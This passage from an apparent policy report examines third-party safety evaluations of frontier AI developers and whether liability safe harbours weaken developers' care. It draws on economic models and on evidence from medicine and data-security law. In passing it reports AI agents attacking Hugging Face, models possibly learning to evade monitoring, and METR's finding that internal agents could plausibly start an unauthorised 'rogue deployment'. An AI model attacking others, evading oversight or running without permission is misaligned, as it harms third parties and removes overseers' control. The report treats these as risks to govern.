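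METR published this on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, which California says OpenAI failed to notice for itself. In fairness to METR, most of the agents ran on a different internal model, although about a tenth of the records in the larger set came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack also came from a test environment, whereas METR had praised the monitoring of models in internal use. METR had focused on what the model could do and warned that an ordinary pre-release evaluation couldn't show whether models were learning to evade monitoring.

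The episode still shows that a favourable judgement of one part of a company's safety work may be a poor guide to another. METR knew about the incidents OpenAI had shared with it. Someone who had read only the reassuring paragraph in June, such as an insurer or a hospital choosing a supplier, could easily have become overconfident.

### Who has to respond to a bad finding

In a voluntary assessment, the developer has to respond only if it has agreed to. METR's public account of its work at Anthropic describes no procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix a problem. When METR found a flaw that left some activity unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours, so the question of a refusal did not become urgent.

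Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make one senior employee responsible for responding to an evaluation's recommendations. At Anthropic, this could be the Responsible Scaling Officer. The developer would publish the recommendations it accepted, a timetable for carrying them out, and its reasons for rejecting the rest. The public could see any unexplained refusal, and so could a court if the weakness later hurt someone.

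The next step up is the board, but Charnock and colleagues leave open how serious a concern must be to reach it. An evaluator that has finished its visit may also not find out until it returns that the developer did nothing. A contract could set a deadline, say 30 days after the report, for the developer to show the evaluator the repair or explain the delay to the board.

Reporting to a government would take more preparation, because the contract would have to name the agency, set the threshold for reporting and say what the evaluator could include. Developers may refuse such terms while assessments are voluntary. In the meantime, Charnock and colleagues want contracts to preserve evaluators' right to report serious wrongdoing to the authorities as whistleblowers.

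Bad findings can also reach a court without anyone's consent. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on its data breach. This risk may make a developer slower to share board minutes or incident reports, which evaluators often need to judge how the company makes decisions.

### Who controls what the public reads

A developer can let an evaluator publish everything, a summary, only a notice that the assessment took place, or nothing. Some agreements might let the developer stop publication after it has seen the findings.

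Exit clauses would make the published results look better than the full set of results. Suppose evaluators carry out ten assessments, four find serious faults, and the developers block publication of three of those four. The public sees seven reports, one of which describes serious faults, so the apparent rate of serious faults is 14% when the real rate is 40%. If developers still had to disclose the dates and purpose of every assessment, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, readers would at least know that three reports were missing.

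Redaction can have a milder version of the same effect. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report apart from a general description of the terms. METR stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report marked it. METR also edited emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments, which it said it hadn't done for GPT-5.6 Sol. It admitted considering that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its substantive claims, but the wording may be gentler than it would otherwise have been.

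Other terms have given METR more freedom. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on METR's own tests, information from developers and the March exercise at Anthropic. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR didn't need the four companies' approval to publish this unfavourable conclusion, but it removed some supporting details without marking each omission.

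Amodei has proposed a narrower rule for Anthropic's embedded reviewers. The company could redact material that is legally privileged, confidential to someone else, or sensitive for security or commercial reasons, but it couldn't redact a finding because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could cover a lot, since any serious flaw might affect sales. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have the evaluator state whether each redaction affects its conclusions, which would warn readers that something important was missing without revealing the secret.

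### Whether findings change releases

The best-documented effect of these assessments is that developers fixed flaws. Anthropic fixed a monitoring bug within a day, and OpenAI says it patched the flaws that METR and Redwood found in its production safeguards. Neither embedded assessment could easily have changed a release, because one examined monitoring systems and the other investigated an attack that had already happened.

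METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol did come before a release, but it was favourable and gave OpenAI no reason to wait. SecureBio's shortened evaluation of GPT-6 Astra also came before the launch, and OpenAI went ahead. None of these cases shows what a developer would do if a trusted evaluator told it that a model was too dangerous to release shortly before the launch. A developer may have delayed or changed a model after such a warning without saying why, and a confidentiality agreement might have prevented the evaluator from telling anyone.

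## Whether legal protection makes developers less careful

The prospect of a lawsuit is one reason for a developer to spend more on reducing a danger it learns of before launch, so a law that removes that prospect could make developers less careful. The California Senate Judiciary Committee made this argument against SB 813 in 2025, writing that immunity "disincentivizes careful planning". Supporters of a safe harbour expect it to make developers more careful, because they would have to pass an audit to get the protection.

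The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out when the fear of paying damages makes a company careful enough. By his reasoning, legal protection may or may not make developers less careful, depending mainly on how often victims recover their losses, what the audit demands and how the law words the protection.

### The cost of care and the cost of lawsuits

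Shavell considers a company that can spend money to make an accident less likely. If it spends *x*, the chance of an accident is *p*(*x*), and an accident does harm worth *h*. Society does best if the company picks the *x* that makes this total as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

The company looks only at its own costs. Victims sue with probability *q*, and they can't collect more than the company's assets, *y*. So it picks the *x* that minimises:

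*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. If victims always sue and the company can always pay, the two totals match and the company takes as much care as society would want. Otherwise it generally takes too little. Shavell assumes strict liability, which means the company has to pay whenever victims sue, however careful it was.

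Suppose a new AI model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Step A would cost the developer $15 million and cut the chance to 0.6%. Step B, which builds on step A, would cost another $15 million and cut the chance to 0.4%.

| Developer's choice | Spending on care | Expected harm | Developer's total if it always pays | Developer's total if victims recover 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
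| Neither step | $0 | $100 million | $100 million | $30 million |
| Step A | $15 million | $60 million | $75 million | $33 million |
| Both steps | $30 million | $40 million | $70 million | $42 million |

A developer that always pays for harm takes both steps, which is also the cheapest result for society. If victims recover only 30% of the time, it takes neither, because step A costs $15 million and saves it only $12 million in expected damages. A rate that low is plausible for some kinds of harm. The victim of a cyberattack may not be able to prove which model the attacker used, and California's rule on purely financial losses would block other claims.

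A developer that underestimates its risks behaves in much the same way. If it believes that each of these chances is a third of the true figure, it will do nothing even if it expects to pay for all the harm. Shavell also argues that when a regulator understands a danger better than the companies do, a compulsory standard can make up for their optimism.

### Protection for passing an audit

Now suppose that a free audit checks for step A and that passing it protects the developer from every claim. A protected developer won't take step B, because step B would cost $15 million and save it nothing. The protection makes the developer less careful only if it would otherwise have taken step B.

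| How often victims recover | Without protection | With protection | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 15% | Neither step | Neither step | None |
| 15% to 37.5% | Neither step | Step A | More care |
| 37.5% to 75% | Step A | Step A | None, but victims lose their compensation |
| More than 75% | Both steps | Step A | Less care |

Legal protection makes developers less careful only where liability was already working well. In that case, society's expected cost rises from $70 million to $75 million. Where victims recover damages between 15% and 37.5% of the time, protection lowers the expected cost from $100 million to $75 million. These amounts depend on invented numbers, but the pattern would hold whenever each additional safety measure reduces risk by less per dollar than the one before.

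Legal protection can leave victims worse off even when it doesn't change how careful the developer is. If victims recover damages half the time, the developer takes step A with or without protection, and the protection reduces victims' expected compensation by $30 million without improving safety.

Lawmakers should consider which lawsuits they are blocking. When a developer's own agents attack a company, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, the victim can often identify the culprit and has a fairly good chance of recovering damages. When a criminal misuses a model, the victim's chance is probably much lower. Dean Ball's proposal, which covered only misuse, is therefore less likely to reduce developers' care than the first version of SB 813.

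A developer that agreed to an audit requiring both steps would have to take both, but it can turn down a voluntary audit. If victims recover 30% of the time, a developer that does nothing expects to pay $30 million. Both steps would cost the same amount, so even a small audit fee would lead it to decline. Where victims rarely recover, a voluntary scheme has to require less because legal protection is worth less to developers. Illinois avoids this problem by making its audit compulsory.

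Whoever writes the audit standard also has to choose a level of care for companies with very different risks. In Shavell's model, the regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard based on the average, and the riskiest companies take too little care. He found that combining a standard with liability is usually best. The regulator can then often set the standard lower than it would without lawsuits, because the threat of being sued leads riskier companies to take more care than the standard requires.

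In his numerical example, companies could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best standard without lawsuits requires each to spend $86.12 on care. If victims sue 90% of the time and companies have $80,000 in assets, the best standard falls to $70. That standard only makes companies spend more if they could cause less than about $13,000 of harm, since the others already spend more than $70 to avoid liability. If victims sue half the time and companies have $60,000, the threat of a lawsuit adds nothing and the best standard is $86.12 again.

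A low safety standard can be good enough when the threat of liability gives developers a reason to exceed it. If a legislature set a modest minimum for AI developers and made meeting it a complete defence, the riskiest developers would have no financial reason to do more.

### Weaker kinds of protection

A presumption that victims can overcome still gives the developer some incentive to be careful. Step B costs $15 million and cuts expected harm by $20 million, so an audited developer takes it only if victims overcome the presumption more than 75% of the time. If they succeed 60% of the time, step A alone costs the developer $51 million in total and both steps cost $54 million, so it takes only step A.

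This assumes that victims would be as likely to win against a developer that had taken step B, but in a negligence case they should be less likely to win. If step B cut their chance of success from 60% to 20%, taking both steps would cost the developer $38 million, and it would take both. A presumption therefore works much better if the developer can prove to a court that it did more than the audit required.

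Lawmakers could also reduce the damages that audited developers pay. If victims always recovered and the discount was 20%, step A alone would cost the developer $63 million and both steps $62 million, so the developer would still take both. With a 30% discount, it would take only step A. A small change in the discount could therefore determine whether the developer takes step B, and legislators wouldn't know the cost of each step when they set the discount.

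An exception for known faults might be easier to get right. Suppose the developer has passed the audit and then discovers a fault that step B would fix. With full protection, it saves $15 million by leaving the fault alone. If the law withdrew protection from developers that ignored known faults, leaving this one alone would expose the developer to $18 million in expected damages, even if victims recovered only 30% of the time. Fixing the fault would then cost the developer less than ignoring it, but it would spend even less if it had never looked for the fault.

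### Developers that can't pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they could do. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because they have nothing more to lose. If the developer in the example can pay at most $5 billion, its expected cost, including both precautions and liability, is $50 million if it does nothing, $45 million if it takes step A and $50 million if it takes both steps. It therefore takes step A and skips step B, even though victims always sue and win.

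That result depends on strict liability. Under negligence law, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. If courts decided that reasonable care meant both steps, the developer could take them for $30 million and owe no damages, while stopping at A would still cost it $45 million. It would take both steps as long as it could pay more than $3 billion in damages. Shavell proves more generally that negligence can keep injurers careful at levels of wealth where strict liability no longer does.

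Courts would have to know that a careful developer takes step B, and victims would have to prove that the developer they were suing hadn't. Both would be difficult if step B was a new technique that only one or two companies had tried. A safe harbour for step A would also remove the advantage of negligence law, because the audit's standard would replace the court's.

Even the richest developer could not pay for the very largest disasters, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent them. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a $16 trillion AI disaster, on the scale of Weil's COVID-19 figure, by 0.2 percentage points. The precaution would be worth up to $32 billion to society, but a developer that could pay $500 billion would spend at most $1 billion on it, even under strict liability. A safe harbour would reduce that $1 billion to nothing, but most of the gap would exist without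 one.

Liability alone can't close that gap. Shavell's possible remedies include direct safety regulation, criminal penalties and compulsory insurance. Insurance makes companies more careful only if insurers can see what precautions they take. Shavell thinks a combination would be best because each remedy has defects. Regulation, for instance, can force a company to take precautions, but it doesn't make the company pay for the remaining risk, so too many companies may take up the dangerous activity.

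*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four grounds for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit and how much each system costs to run. Frontier AI developers know much more than officials about their own models, which favours liability. But they may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and victims may be unable to trace some harms to a particular model, and both problems favour regulation.

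### Whether protection brings useful models to market

Liability can also affect whether a developer releases a model. Suppose the developer in the example would earn $50 million from the model before paying for safety or damages. If it always paid for harm, even a careful release would cost it $70 million, so it would not release the model. With full protection for step A, it would spend $15 million and release the model.

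If the $50 million is the model's only benefit, society would be better off without the release. But the model might also be worth $150 million to people who don't pay the developer, such as patients who benefit from faster medical research. Society would then gain from the release, but full liability would prevent it.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that legal protection can be beneficial because it encourages safe companies to enter the market. In their model, some companies are already safe and others need to take precautions. Courts sometimes confuse the two and punish a safe company for omitting precautions it didn't need, so some safe companies stay out of the market. A regulator that sorts companies in advance can reduce the damages that safe ones fear. The regulator also makes mistakes, so it protects some dangerous companies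 too.

They conclude that compliance with the regulator's standard should end liability only if the activity is so valuable that society gains even when companies are careless. Otherwise, compliance should reduce damages without eliminating them. They think full immunity might be efficient for some very beneficial drugs, but not for cars or aeroplanes.

In the example, a careless release causes $100 million of expected harm, so a model worth $200 million to society would pass the test. A model with a 1% chance of causing a $16 trillion disaster would have to be worth more than $160 billion. Many ordinary AI products would probably qualify for full immunity, but the most dangerous models would qualify only if their benefits were enormous. People who disagree about the chance of disaster would also disagree about whether those benefits were large enough.

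Schwartzstein and Shleifer set aside the problem of companies that can't pay damages, which is a serious omission for catastrophic risks. Their argument also depends on courts deterring useful activity. There is little sign of this among the largest companies, since frontier developers have kept releasing models without any general protection from lawsuits. A small developer might be easier to deter.

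### Doctors whom patients couldn't sue

Medicine provides some of the best evidence on how people behave when the law stops victims from suing them. For decades, active-duty members of the US armed forces couldn't sue over careless treatment in military hospitals. Their spouses and children could, and both service members and their families could sue over careless treatment in civilian hospitals.

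In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared the treatment that service members and their relatives received. The two groups differ in more than their right to sue, so the researchers also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. They estimated that immunity from malpractice suits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Doctors seem to have dropped some tests and treatments that mainly protected them from lawsuits.

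This is good evidence that immunity doesn't always make people careless. But when a military patient's family did sue, the government paid any damages, not the doctor, so the study can't show how people behave when the law protects their own money, as an AI safe harbour would protect a developer's. Doctors also meet the patients they might hurt and can lose their licences, whereas a developer may never have heard of the people its model harms.

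The rarity of catastrophes is a bigger obstacle to measuring the effect of legal protection on AI safety. Hospitals treat enough patients for researchers to look for a rise in deaths or complications. If protection raised the chance of a catastrophe from 0.4% to 0.6% per AI release, it would cause an average of one extra catastrophe in every 500 releases. No study of a few dozen models could detect that, so a finding of "no measurable harm" would be much less reassuring for AI than for medicine.

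Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, studied changes in the standard that doctors had to meet. Many American states once judged doctors by local custom and later switched to a national standard. This raised the standard where local care had been poor and arguably lowered it where care had been unusually good. Using national hospital records starting in 1979, they found signs that treatment improved where the standard rose, but no evidence that it got worse where the standard fell or where states limited damages.

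If AI developers responded in the same way, what an audit required would matter more than how much a developer stood to pay. A demanding audit could improve safety, and liability protection for companies that passed might do little harm. But the evidence on the effect of damages is mixed. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable hospital injuries became more common in five states after they capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005.

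Doctors may keep up good habits after the legal standard falls, because their training and colleagues encourage them to. But frontier AI developers have far fewer peers to learn from, and their safety practices are only a few years old. A developer that had never taken a particular precaution would have no habit to keep up.

### Safe harbours for data security

State cybersecurity laws are closer in design to the AI proposals. Ohio's 2018 act gives a business a legal defence if its security programme follows a recognised framework and suits the business's size and the sensitivity of its data. When the framework changes, the business has a year to update its programme. Ohio doesn't issue certificates, so a business finds out whether it qualifies only if it gets sued. That makes the defence a weaker incentive than a certificate, but a court can examine what the business actually did.

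Other states protect businesses differently. Utah's 2021 law denies the defence to a business that knew of a threat, failed to act on it within a reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result. This resembles the exception that makes the developer in the example fix its known fault. Connecticut's law of the same year protects businesses only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses. In 2024 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a broader safe harbour, arguing that it would encourage companies to do the minimum to protect people's data.

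There doesn't seem to be a good study of whether any of these laws reduced breaches, and one would be hard to design. A national retailer usually protects Ohio customers' data with the same systems as everyone else's, so comparing Ohio with its neighbours would reveal little. Companies that adopt a security framework may also get better at noticing breaches, so reported breaches could rise even as security improved.

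Shavell's reasoning gives some grounds for thinking the laws help. Victims of a data breach often can't prove that it cost them money, so businesses probably pay for only a small part of the harm they cause. Legal protection can lead a company in that position to take a first step it would otherwise skip. Data breaches are a poor guide to cases where victims can easily prove their losses, such as an attack by a developer's own agents that shuts down a hospital.

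Security frameworks also draw on specialists' long experience of which precautions work against ordinary breaches. An AI audit standard for catastrophic risks would have very little such experience to draw on. A developer could follow the standard faithfully and earn legal protection for precautions that had never been tested in the kind of disaster they were meant to prevent.
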